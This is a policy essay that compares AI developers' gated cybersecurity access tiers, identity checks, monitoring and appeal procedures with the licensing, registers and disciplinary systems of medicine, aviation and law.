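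However, anyone writing rules for software to enforce in advance has to foresee the exceptions. In an in-flight emergency, American pilots may break the general flying rules as far as necessary and explain themselves later. The published rules for Daybreak and Anthropic's programme contain no such exception. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and according to Goller, the people responding could not use frontier models during the incident.

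Blue would now cover that kind of response, but only for a team that already had approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is long enough for an intruder to do a great deal of damage. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand was slowing those reviews in December 2026.

Software also blocks work that is within scope. OpenAI warns approved users in its troubleshooting guide that this can happen when a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous. Sometimes a filter stops the request or sends it to a different model, and sometimes the model declines. The user can complain to OpenAI, but her work stops in the meantime. A doctor rarely has this problem, because a medical board usually reviews her actions afterwards, when she can explain them, but by then the patient may already have been harmed.

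### Rules that change with each model

The table of OpenAI's tiers could soon be out of date. On 21 November, Blue did not reduce refusals on Astra for anyone, but nine days later it did for Blue users in organisations with Red approval. GPT-5.5-Cyber will leave the API on 1 February 2027. The default for requests that do not specify a tier has also changed. On earlier models they received the highest tier available, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards they receive the standard safeguards, so a firm that switches models without changing its software could lose its reduced refusals and not know why.

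Anthropic made a larger change to its scope. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explained in July 2026 that the old single level of approval could unlock both exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools. For the models it released that autumn, Anthropic moved developing exploits and offensive tools into Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. Existing members could keep their old terms on the models they were already using.

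A profession's scope of practice changes far more slowly, partly because professions fight over it. In 2020 California passed a law to let experienced nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) work without a doctor's supervision, but none could practise fully independently until 2026. Patients who couldn't find a doctor had to wait, but everyone involved knew the rules years in advance. By contrast, a security firm that signs a one-year contract cannot be sure that its tier will still permit the work on the best available model when the contract ends.

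### Task, model or danger

What a tier permits could depend on the task, the model or how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI's table combines all three, which is partly why it is so complicated.

Tasks change the least. When GPT-5.5 was the default model, OpenAI's help page listed three groups of security work: writing secure software, defending systems and authorised attack testing. It listed the same three in November, when the table had many more models. Users also understand tasks, because they already plan their work that way. But the developer has to infer the task from the request, and an attacker will describe his as harmless.

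A rule about which models each tier can use is the easiest to enforce, because every request specifies a model. But a general model can write emails as well as exploits, so a rule based on the model alone would block a lot of harmless work. OpenAI avoids this by leaving its general models open to everyone and varying their safeguards.

OpenAI's reluctance to extend Blue automatically to each new model looks more reasonable given what happened when pilots' existing permission carried over to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing kept the MAX within the type rating for earlier 737s, so their pilots could switch to it after a short computer course. The course did not mention a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. The system activated wrongly on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then required simulator training.

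Tiers exist because of danger, so the level of danger should determine how strict they are. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6-Cyber was highly capable in cybersecurity but below its "Critical" threshold, and made it available to every Red organisation. It was more cautious with Astra. But a danger rating applies to the whole model, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular request is acceptable.

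The most workable arrangement is probably to define scope by task and require a higher tier for tasks that involve more dangerous capabilities. A new model would then change a user's permissions only if it made some task more dangerous. Anthropic's tiers are closer to this than OpenAI's, because every Anthropic tier includes the same models and only the top tier covers the most severe techniques and the most critical targets. Limits on the kind of target may also be easier for software to enforce than limits on who owns it, because the control system of a power grid looks quite different from an online shop.

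## The register: who can check that a permission is valid

When a tester sends a request to a frontier model, the developer's software can look up her access tier, but a client considering hiring her cannot. A patient choosing a surgeon can check whether the surgeon is registered, because medical regulators publish their registers.

Professional registers let the public check that someone is licensed, let employers see past disciplinary action, and let licensing bodies stop someone who has lost a licence in one place from starting again in another. A single register rarely does all three well, because a hospital needs to know things about a doctor that the doctor would not want every patient to read.

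### Checking a doctor

Britain's medical register first appeared in 1859, to help patients tell qualified doctors from unqualified ones. A printed register goes out of date as soon as the regulator suspends someone, so the General Medical Council (GMC) now keeps the register online and updates it in real time, according to its *Developing the UK medical register*. Anyone can check whether a doctor holds a licence to practise, is registered as a GP or a specialist, and has any disciplinary history since 20 October 2005, according to the GMC's *What's on our registers?*.

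Digital Health's *GMC doctor search now shows restrictions* (2005) reported that the General Medical Council (GMC) had added restrictions on doctors' practice to its online search after the Shipman Inquiry called the previous arrangement "unhelpful to the public". Before the change, patients who looked up a restricted doctor saw a message that no information was available, and had to ring the GMC and ask specifically about conditions. The inquiry had investigated Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered about 215 of his patients. The new search would not have shown any restrictions on Shipman, because the GMC had let him continue practising without them after he was convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions to get drugs for himself.

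In January 2016 the GMC register covered more than 270,000 doctors, and users had searched it over seven million times in the previous year, according to MDDUS's *More information about doctors on GMC register*. That is about 26 searches per doctor, and many probably came from employers. Organisations can also subscribe to download the register, which lets a hospital check all its doctors at once.

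### What a new employer sees

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators found that the captain had reacted wrongly to the stall warning. He had failed three flight tests for certificates or ratings before Colgan hired him, but mentioned only one on his application. His certificates were valid, so checking them would not have revealed the other two failures.

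In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to build a database of pilots' records. The FAA did not finish the rule for the database until 2021, after repeated criticism of the delay, according to Air Freight News' *Airline pilot records to be tracked in long-sought safety rule*. AOPA's *FAA releases final rule on pilot records database* reported that operators then had three years and 90 days to comply fully. The system therefore took about 15 years from the accident to full operation.

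The FAA's *Pilot Records Database* rule (2021) requires airlines and air-tour companies to review a pilot's records before the pilot starts work. According to the Virginia Department of Aviation's *FAA Establishes Pilot Records Database*, the database includes failed applications for certificates and ratings, accidents, enforcement actions, drug and alcohol records, employers' final disciplinary actions and the reasons pilots left their jobs. Companies that fly their own staff in corporate jets must report to the database but do not have to consult it. The FAA keeps the required records for the pilot's lifetime, and an employer needs the pilot's written consent to see them.

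### Starting again in another state

American states license doctors separately, so a doctor who lost his licence in Ohio could once apply for one in Florida, where the board might not find out. Congress passed a law in 1986 partly to prevent this, and it led to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which opened in 1990. Insurers must report malpractice payments to the data bank, hospitals must report serious restrictions on a doctor's privileges, and state boards must report action against licences. It also records health-related criminal convictions and exclusions from government health programmes.

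State boards may query the data bank, but hospitals are the only health care organisations that federal law requires to do so, according to the NPDB's *Hospitals*. A hospital must check each practitioner who applies to join its staff or asks for privileges, and again every two years. If it doesn't, the law presumes that it knew whatever it would have found in the data bank. A patient who sues the hospital over a doctor's mistake can use that presumption in court.

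Patients cannot search the NPDB, though practitioners can see the reports about themselves. One argument for keeping it closed is that a malpractice payment is poor evidence of a mistake. Insurers sometimes settle weak claims because a trial would cost more, and under the 1986 law a settlement does not create a presumption of malpractice. Hospitals also rely on doctors to judge their colleagues frankly, and doctors might be less frank if the results became public. These arguments are weaker for state boards' final decisions, which many boards publish themselves.

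The data bank is only as complete as the reports it receives. In 2009 Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that about half of American hospitals had not reported any restriction on a doctor's privileges in 17 years. Before the data bank opened, the government expected about 5,000 such reports a year, but it received about 650. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report. But a hospital can also avoid reporting by choosing a shorter suspension, because it has to report a restriction only if it lasts more than 30 days or the doctor resigns during an investigation. The data bank asks hospitals to attest that they have reported everything they should, but this also relies on the hospital's word.

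### Private lists of approved users

OpenAI and Anthropic have named some prominent partners, but neither publishes a full list of the people and organisations it has approved. Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program check their status by signing in to a portal that their clients cannot see. Approval does not carry over between separate accounts, even within one company. The White House also keeps a list of "trusted partners", and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes how little outsiders understand it.

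Some companies announce their own approval. Segal (2026) announced the approval of Tamnoon, the security company she runs, in *Tamnoon Accepted into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program (CVP)*, and Cycode published a similar announcement. Clients cannot use either announcement to confirm that the approval is still in force. Tamnoon published its own in June 2026, before Anthropic divided the programme into tiers, so clients cannot tell from it what Tamnoon may do now.

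Anthropic probably wouldn't accept such an announcement as evidence of an applicant's credentials. It asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A client who wanted to check Anthropic's own approvals would find no such source. She could ask the tester for the PDF that Anthropic lets applicants download, but it is only a copy of the application and the terms.

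### What developers share

Since each developer keeps its own list, two developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same person without either knowing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly. When they applied to OpenAI for personal research, they passed the identity check but then received a message that they could not be verified or that their account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result. The researcher suspected a bug, possibly because they had first applied as an organisation by mistake. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this account, and it doesn't show how often such disagreements happen.

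The obvious place to share decisions would be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share, and permits them to use the information to build profiles of attackers. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information in all three categories. Neither document mentions sharing the names of applicants whom a developer has approved, refused or banned.

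The agreement might cover a known attacker who applies for access, but it probably does not cover everyone a developer turns down. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to refuse the same customers may be organising an illegal boycott. The Forum says its legal arrangements keep the current exchange within the law.

Developers cooperate against some customers when their own business is at stake. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information in April 2026 to detect rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. Developers have less commercial reason to warn one another about a malicious tester, since a developer that reports misuse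 also reveals that it approved the wrong person, as a hospital does when it reports a bad surgeon.

### Applying to four developers

Suppose that four developers offer similar models and each stops 90 per cent of malicious applicants. If their checks are independent, the probability that an attacker gets past at least one of them is:

*1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34*

Of 100 attackers who apply to all four developers, about 34 therefore get access from at least one, compared with 10 if there were only one developer. It makes little difference to the public which developer gave the attacker access.

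Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because developers look at similar evidence. Suppose that five of the 100 attackers have such good cover stories that they always pass, while each of the other 95 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each developer's check. Each developer still stops 90 per cent of attackers, but only about 23 attackers now get access from at least one developer. The number would be 10 if any attacker who could fool one developer could fool them all.

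The developers could instead share their refusals. If each automatically rejected anyone another had refused, an attacker would have only one chance, and the number who got in would fall from 34 to 10. This assumes that the developers can recognise an attacker who applies again. One with a second passport, or a front company with several employees, could get another chance. An attacker could also apply to all four developers before any had recorded a refusal, or start with the one whose check is weakest.

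Automatic rejection would also spread each developer's mistakes to the others. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, 100 of them malicious, each developer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of legitimate applicants. If the checks are independent, hardly any of the 99,900 legitimate applicants will fail all four. With automatic sharing, 4,995 of them would lose access to every developer after one wrong decision. Sharing would therefore exclude about 200 legitimate users for each additional attacker it kept out.

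A refusal by one developer could instead prompt the others to check the applicant more closely. Suppose that, once warned, they stop 98 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly reject 20 per cent of legitimate ones.

| How developers use a refusal elsewhere | Attackers who get in somewhere | Legitimate applicants whom all four reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They don't know about it | 34 | Fewer than 1 |
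| They reject the applicant automatically | 10 | 4,995 |
| They check the applicant more closely | 15 | 40 |

Closer checks prevent most of the extra attacks and lock out far fewer legitimate users. The figures are invented, but the advantage remains as long as the later developers form their own judgement. Reviewers who see that a competitor has refused someone may be inclined to refuse them too, which would move the results towards the second row.

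Sharing records of removed access would spread mistakes like one OpenAI has already made. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users, then later apologised for the error and told them to reapply. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described losing access a day after receiving it, with no explanation. If OpenAI had been reporting removals to other developers, these users might have lost access elsewhere too, and OpenAI would have had to ask every recipient to correct its records.

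The reason for a refusal therefore matters as much as the refusal itself. A forged passport should concern every developer, but many other reasons for refusal should not. OpenAI refuses applicants in regions where Daybreak isn't available, and withdraws individual approval from people who no longer have a suitable security key. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported country among the reasons for banning an account. A shared record limited to forged documents and confirmed misuse would be smaller than a list of everyone refused, but much more useful.

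### Who should be able to look

A public list of approved users would be the simplest way to let clients check that a tester is approved, but it would also show attackers whose accounts to steal. The US government faces a similar risk with laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and federal law restricts what agencies may disclose about who is registered and where.

Naming organisations is less risky than naming people, and some firms already advertise their approval. If a developer published the names of the 25 people who may use Specialized Access at a bank, an attacker would know whom to target with a fake login page. Developers could reasonably publish a list of firms that sell security services, because those firms' clients need the list, and leave out individuals and firms that test only their own systems.

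A query service reveals less. The client would enter the tester's name or an approval number, and the developer would confirm whether the approval was valid and for which tier. The developer could require the tester's consent, as the FAA's database does, and limit the number of searches so that nobody could reconstruct the list. However, the developer would learn who was asking about whom, and a bank might not want an AI company to know that it was about to test its defences. Clients also could not check anyone while the service was down.

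### How a signed credential works

The tester could also carry proof of her approval as a digital credential. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's technical standards, has published one for what it calls verifiable credentials. These depend on pairs of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

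Suppose that a developer approves a tester for its higher cybersecurity tier, and a client wants to check.

1. The tester's device creates a pair of keys, and she sends the public key to the developer.
2. The developer writes a short record containing her tier, her firm, an expiry date, her public key and a position on a status list. It signs the record with its own private key and sends it to her. This signed record is the credential.
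3. The client's software asks her for proof and sends a random number.
4. Her device signs the random number with her private key and returns it with the credential. Because the number is new each time, a thief who has recorded an earlier exchange cannot reuse it.
5. The client's software gets the developer's public key from the developer's website. It uses this key to confirm that the developer signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It then uses the tester's public key to confirm that she signed the random number, and checks the expiry date.
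6. The software downloads the status list, a long string of zeros and ones with one position for each credential. A zero at her position means that the credential is still valid.

To revoke the credential, the developer changes her zero to a one. The Consortium's standard requires each list to have room for at least 131,072 credentials, so the developer cannot tell from the download whose status the client is checking. The client must download a fresh copy, though, because a copy from yesterday will not show a revocation made this morning.

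The client learns that the developer approved whoever controls the tester's key, and sees the tier and expiry date of that approval. The client may not need the tester's name. Some credentials let the holder reveal only selected fields while the client can still check the signature, so a client who just wants to confirm the tier could see only the tier and expiry date. The credential does not show that the tester is competent, or that the owner of a server has agreed to a test. The tester could also lend her device to a colleague, so a client who needs to know who will do the work should still check her identity.

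OpenAI already relies on this kind of signed information for the security keys that individual Daybreak users must have. When a user registers a key, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies before accepting the key. Users can look up certified key models in a public directory before they buy one. A client can therefore check more easily whether a tester's security key is certified than whether the tester has approval.

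A credential works well for a client checking a tester, because the tester wants to show it. It would not help a developer learn that another developer had refused an applicant or revoked their access, because the applicant can choose not to disclose this, as the Colgan captain did with his failed tests. Developers would need a query service for this, with a duty to report to it and a duty to check it, as hospitals have with the data bank.

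Developers might also accept one another's credentials to save honest applicants from repeating the same checks. The researcher on OpenAI's forum would have welcomed that. But if each of the four developers in the example automatically accepted the others' approvals, the 34 attackers who got past at least one would gain access to all four.

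## Monitoring, discipline and appeal

A register is useful only if somebody detects misconduct by licence holders and updates the register. Licence holders also need a way to contest disciplinary decisions, because an accusation may be false. The professions handle these cases slowly and give the accused many protections, while AI developers can act in minutes but promise their users far fewer protections.

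### A doctor, a tribunal and two courts

In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) investigates doctors, but separate tribunals decide the most serious cases. The GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) describes this process. Staff first decide whether a complaint is serious enough to investigate. If it is, they collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports, and ask the doctor to comment on them. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, then close the case, give advice or a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or refer the case to a tribunal, which can suspend the doctor or remove them from the register. The tribunal applies the civil standard of proof, so the GMC must show that its allegations are more likely than not to be true.

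Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a junior doctor in Leicester when Jack Adcock, a six-year-old in her care, died of sepsis in 2011. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, so the tribunal did not have to establish the facts again. In June 2017 it suspended her for 12 months. The GMC considered this too lenient and appealed. The High Court struck her off in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. Few cases go this far, but hers shows why the tribunal's separation from the GMC matters, since the GMC wanted her struck off and could not do so on its own authority.

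Most complaints to the GMC end at the first stage. In 2025 it made decisions on 13,465 complaints, 25 per cent more than the year before, and opened 997 investigations. Only 160 new tribunal hearings took place. Pulse's *GMC fitness-to-practise hearings taking nearly two years to process* reports that the median case took 95 weeks, down from 106 a year earlier, and that 180 cases had been open for three years or more. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the GMC, still found that it met all five standards for fitness-to-practise work, but the MDU, which defends doctors in these cases, said waiting doctors were "left in limbo".

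An interim orders tribunal can restrict a doctor before the allegations are proved, so patients do not have to wait two years for protection. It assesses the risk and makes no finding of guilt. In 2025 these tribunals suspended 55 doctors, imposed conditions on 229 and made no order in 66 cases. They usually sit in private and review each order about every six months.

### Two pilots who flew past Minneapolis

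In October 2009 the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight from San Diego flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination, and did not answer air traffic controllers for more than an hour. They told investigators they had been using their laptops. Six days after the flight, the FAA revoked both pilots' certificates by emergency order.

Normally the FAA tells a pilot what penalty it proposes and lets him respond. If it then suspends or revokes his certificate, he can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, and keep flying until the NTSB decides. An emergency order takes effect at once, even if he appeals, but the deadlines are much shorter. He has two days to ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency, and the NTSB must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60.

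A judge at the NTSB hears the evidence, and the FAA must prove its case to the same civil standard as the GMC. Either side can then appeal to the NTSB's board members, and a pilot who loses there can go to a federal court. The Northwest pilots appealed but settled in March 2010. They accepted the revocation, and the FAA let them apply for new certificates that August, about two months before the usual one-year wait ended.

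### A lawyer's nine years

The prosecutors who handle lawyer discipline in California work for the State Bar and bring their cases before the State Bar Court. They must prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the GMC or the FAA has to meet. The court can recommend that a lawyer be suspended or disbarred, but the California Supreme Court makes the final decision.

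Drexel Bradshaw managed a trust for an elderly client. He set up a construction company that employed his son, then had the trust pay it about $150,000 to repair the client's house without seeking other bids. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) recounts the disciplinary case, which began when prosecutors charged him in 2016. The trial judge found him culpable on every charge and recommended disbarment. In 2018 the State Bar Court's appeal panel cleared him of every charge. The California Supreme Court told the panel to reconsider because a probate court had meanwhile found misconduct, and in 2023 the panel recommended a six-month suspension. The Supreme Court disbarred him in July 2025.

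The same evidence had led to disbarment, exoneration, a short suspension and disbarment again. Appeals can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. This client's family waited nine years for the outcome.

In the year to June 2025 the prosecutors opened a record 21,205 cases and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, of whom 69 lost their licences. They closed another 745 minor cases with a warning letter or an agreement that imposed no discipline. Cases that reached the State Bar Court took an average of 757 days to get there, up from 517 five years earlier. The court can stop or restrict a lawyer's practice in the meantime if the lawyer poses a substantial threat of harm.

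### What a developer can see

Members of the public made 80 per cent of the complaints that the GMC decided on in 2025, and employers made only 190. The GMC therefore usually hears about harm after it has happened, and only if somebody notices and complains. A developer's software, by contrast, can check every request before the model answers.

A single request often looks harmless. An attacker might ask about a piece of network software on Monday, a flaw in it on Tuesday and a way to hide his tracks on Wednesday. Monitoring software needs a record of the earlier requests to detect the pattern, so this kind of monitoring requires data retention.

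Anthropic requires organisations in its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention, unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. By default, they must also allow human review of what automated checks flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported a 30-day retention period for business users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

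Retention of records is a problem for security firms. A record of a penetration test may describe every unrepaired flaw in a client's network, and the client may have forbidden the firm to let anyone else keep it.

OpenAI treats approval for Daybreak and data retention separately. Eligible API customers can have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Until recently, its safety software could therefore check only one of these customers' interactions at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. A second version, still in development in August, would keep the content on OpenAI's infrastructure but encrypt it with keys that only the customer holds.

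When the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the alert's category and severity but cannot read the content. The customer receives the full alert and can show OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal. OpenAI now requires this system for any zero-retention project that uses GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI's software can check every request, but its staff may be unable to read any of them. OpenAI was still testing Private Safety Processing when it announced the system, and gave no figures for how much misuse it catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

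Even perfect monitoring of requests would miss what users later do with the output. A tester can obtain a working exploit for a lawful job and sell it a month later without using the model again. The GMC hears about harm late, but patients do report their injuries to it. When an attacker encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital usually cannot tell whether a model contributed to the attack, or which one, so it does not know which developer to complain to.

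### How access ends

Anthropic has described its power to end access in three ways since September 2026. In a message to an approved user, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), it reserved the right to revoke or narrow the approval if the user's activity fell outside the approved uses. In October it wrote that it could "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", with no condition. By December it had added the condition that it must see activity that violates its policies, but it also reserved the right to act at any time and "in our sole discretion".

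Narrowing access could be a useful lesser penalty. For example, Anthropic could move a careless testing firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access, much as a tribunal can bar a surgeon from one type of operation. But its guide does not explain when it would narrow access rather than withdraw it. An organisation whose application fails can reapply after seven days. The guide does not mention an appeal for an organisation that loses access later, though the September message included a form for disputing individual blocks.

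OpenAI gives ordinary users a clearer procedure than it gives applicants for Daybreak. In its guide to account penalties, OpenAI describes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. A notice gives the reason, and the user can ask for a review. But when someone fails the identity check for Daybreak, support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. The applicant may get another attempt, but OpenAI does not promise one.

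Barring support staff from overriding the result is sensible, because an attacker could otherwise persuade a junior employee to do it. But OpenAI's guide does not name anyone who can reconsider a failed check, whereas a doctor who loses a GMC licence can go to a tribunal.

When OpenAI withdraws individual access because of a user's security settings, it tells her what is wrong, but fixing the problem does not restore her access. She must verify her identity again and pass another review. In California, by contrast, a doctor can normally restore a recently expired licence by completing the renewal and paying the fees. Anthropic similarly restores access to organisations that exceed their user limit once they are back within it.

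Figures are available only for Anthropic's bans on accounts of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with special access.

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 per cent |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 per cent |

The first row comes from Anthropic (2025) and the second from Anthropic (2026). The low success rate of appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were correct, or that Anthropic's reviewers rarely disagree with their colleagues. Anthropic says the Safeguards team that enforces the rules also investigates the appeals. Nobody outside the company checks a sample of the team's decisions.

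### The users OpenAI removed by mistake

The Daybreak Blue users who lost access through OpenAI's technical error had not broken any rule. OpenAI assesses their new applications under its current requirements and does not guarantee that they will regain access. If those requirements have become stricter since the users joined, they could permanently lose an approval they would otherwise have kept.

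OpenAI's guide does not explain what went wrong. If the fault had let people through without a proper identity check, OpenAI had good reason to check them again, but less reason to cut them all off first.

The FAA deals with a similar problem when it discovers that an examiner has not been testing pilots properly. It can require the pilots to take the test again, but they normally keep their certificates if they arrange the retest promptly. OpenAI could likewise have given users a week to repeat the check and immediately suspended only those whose recent activity looked suspicious. Some impostors might have kept access for another week, but they had already had it for some time, and the monitoring would have continued.

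Compensation is another gap. A freelance tester who loses access halfway through a job may have to refund her client. Professional regulators rarely pay compensation for their mistakes either, which is one reason they normally have to prove a case before taking away someone's livelihood.

### The professions and the developers compared

| | Professions | Access programmes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Mostly complaints, after the event | Software that checks requests as they arrive |
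| Speed | Days or weeks for urgent restrictions, often years for a final decision | Seconds to block a request, with no published deadline for reviewing a withdrawal |
| Reasons | Written charges and a reasoned decision | Sometimes a notice of what is wrong, but no details of OpenAI's identity checks |
| Right to reply | Before the final decision | Mostly afterwards, by form, email or new application |
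| Independent appeal | A tribunal, another agency or a court | None in either developer's guide |
| Penalties | From a warning to loss of the licence | Withdrawal, or narrower access at Anthropic |

Developers are better at detecting misuse and act on it faster, but the professions are better at everything that protects the accused. Copying the professions' whole procedure would be a mistake, because a developer that had to wait 95 weeks before acting could not stop an attack that takes an afternoon.

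The FAA's emergency orders show how to combine speed with a fair hearing. A developer could suspend access immediately, have someone who was not involved check within two days whether the suspension was justified, and reach a final decision within 60 days. There are too many ordinary accounts for this procedure. Anthropic's 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 averaged more than 280 a day. The procedure is better suited to the special tiers, because they have far fewer users and those users have more to lose.

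The standard of proof could change with the stage. Reasonable suspicion should be enough to suspend someone for two days. To ban someone permanently, the developer should have to show that misuse is more likely than not, especially if other developers might learn of the ban. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide specifies a standard.

### Whether to give reasons

Developers have a good argument for keeping some of their reasons for rejections and bans secret. If OpenAI told an applicant that it had rejected his forged passport because the lettering was slightly wrong, he could order a better forgery. If Anthropic told a banned user that 40 suspicious requests in an hour had triggered an alert, he could open another account and stay below that rate. Banks face the same problem, and American law forbids them to tell a customer that they have reported him for suspicious activity.

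Withholding the reason for a loss of access hurts honest users, because they can't correct a mistake they don't know about. For example, a tester may have lost access because a company register listed an old name for her client. One document could resolve this, but if she doesn't know the reason, she may not think to send it.

A developer could instead give its reasons in confidence to whoever hears the appeal. Britain has done this since 1997 in immigration cases that involve secret intelligence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but generally may not discuss it with him. This is better than no challenge at all, but an advocate who cannot ask the person where he was on a particular day may miss a simple explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that suspects placed under strict controls at home must be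 told enough about the allegations to answer them.

Developers could similarly tell users what they allegedly did without revealing which signal raised the alarm. A notice such as "Your account attacked a server that belongs to a company you had not named as a client" would give an honest tester the chance to produce a contract. The developer could disclose the signal only to the appeal body.

Identity checks are the hardest case for this approach, because the allegation and the detection method are nearly the same. Telling someone that their document appears to be forged helps a forger a little. The case for secrecy is weaker for misuse of a model, because attackers can learn a lot by noticing which requests the model refuses. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends the customer the full alert. That makes sense when the customer is a firm and the suspect may be one of its employees, but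 it still shows that OpenAI considers some explanations safe enough to share.

An appeal body also needs evidence. With a 30-day retention period, the requests that led to a ban could be deleted before the hearing, so a developer should preserve them as soon as a user appeals. Under zero data retention, the customer holds the evidence and decides whether to show it. An innocent firm will probably share its records, and the appeal body could draw some inference from a refusal. When Anthropic reviews an appeal over identity, it can consult the records held by Persona, which handles identity checks for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

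### Someone who needs access only once

The threat of losing a licence works on people who want to keep it. In the simplest model, a person is deterred if:

*p × L > G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is what the person would lose if caught, and *G* is what they would gain from the misconduct.

Suppose that a surgeon has 20 years left to work and would earn $200,000 a year less outside medicine. Losing her licence would cost her $4 million. Even a 5 per cent chance of being caught would cost her $200,000 on average, which is more than she would gain from a $50,000 fraud. Now suppose that an attacker expects to make $50,000 from one afternoon with a model, and that his account is worth perhaps $200 to him afterwards. He would go ahead even if the developer were certain to revoke the account that evening.

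In the professions, too, licence penalties cannot deter someone who plans to cause harm and never use the licence again. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his illness from his employer, deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, including himself.

Monitoring can stop an attacker it doesn't deter, if it works quickly enough. If an agent needs three hours to break into a network and the developer suspends the account after 20 minutes, the attack may fail. But if the attacker needs only one answer, suspending the account after he has read it is too late to stop the attack, so the safeguards have to block the answer itself.

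Revocation is a much better deterrent for established security firms than for users with less to lose. A firm that has trained its staff on a model and promised clients quick results would lose a lot of business if it lost access, so it has good reason to supervise its testers.

### What contracts and criminal law add

A contract can let the developer claim damages from a firm and require the firm to keep its own logs and cooperate with an investigation. These terms hardly matter to a criminal who signed up through a front company with no money. The developer must also be willing to sue its own customer, and it may have lost little if the victim is someone else.

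Criminal penalties are far heavier than the loss of an account. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deliberately damaging computers can bring ten years in prison for a first offence, and life if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Developing a biological weapon can also bring a life sentence. Including these penalties in the formula makes *L* very large, even for someone who needs the model only once.

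This deters him only if he believes the police could find and arrest him. Retained requests make the identity check a stronger deterrent because they can connect his real name to the preparation of an attack. They help less if he used a stolen identity, if the victim discovers the attack after the developer has deleted its records, or if he works for a foreign government that will not hand him over.

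Criminal law also supports a medical board's decisions more fully than a developer's. A doctor who keeps practising after the board revokes her licence commits a crime even if she harms no one. A banned user who returns to a model under a new name breaks the developer's terms, but it is less clear whether he commits a crime. In 2016 a US appeals court held that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. A prosecutor could try the same argument against a banned user, but that case concerned a business that had received a formal letter, while many banned AI users receive only an automated email.

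## The issuer: developer, government or independent body

A user who loses access to a restricted model has to ask the developer to restore it, and the developer also wrote the rules, examined her application and approved it. In medicine, aviation and law, several bodies share the work of setting the standard, examining applicants, deciding who gets the licence and hearing appeals.

### Who does each job

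| | Doctor (California) | Private pilot (United States) | Lawyer (California) | Daybreak Blue applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets the standard | Legislature and Medical Board | Congress and the FAA | Legislature, Supreme Court and State Bar | OpenAI |
| Examines | The two national bodies that run the USMLE | A private examiner with FAA authority | State Bar's Committee of Bar Examiners | Persona for identity, OpenAI for everything else |
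| Decides | Medical Board | FAA | California Supreme Court | OpenAI |
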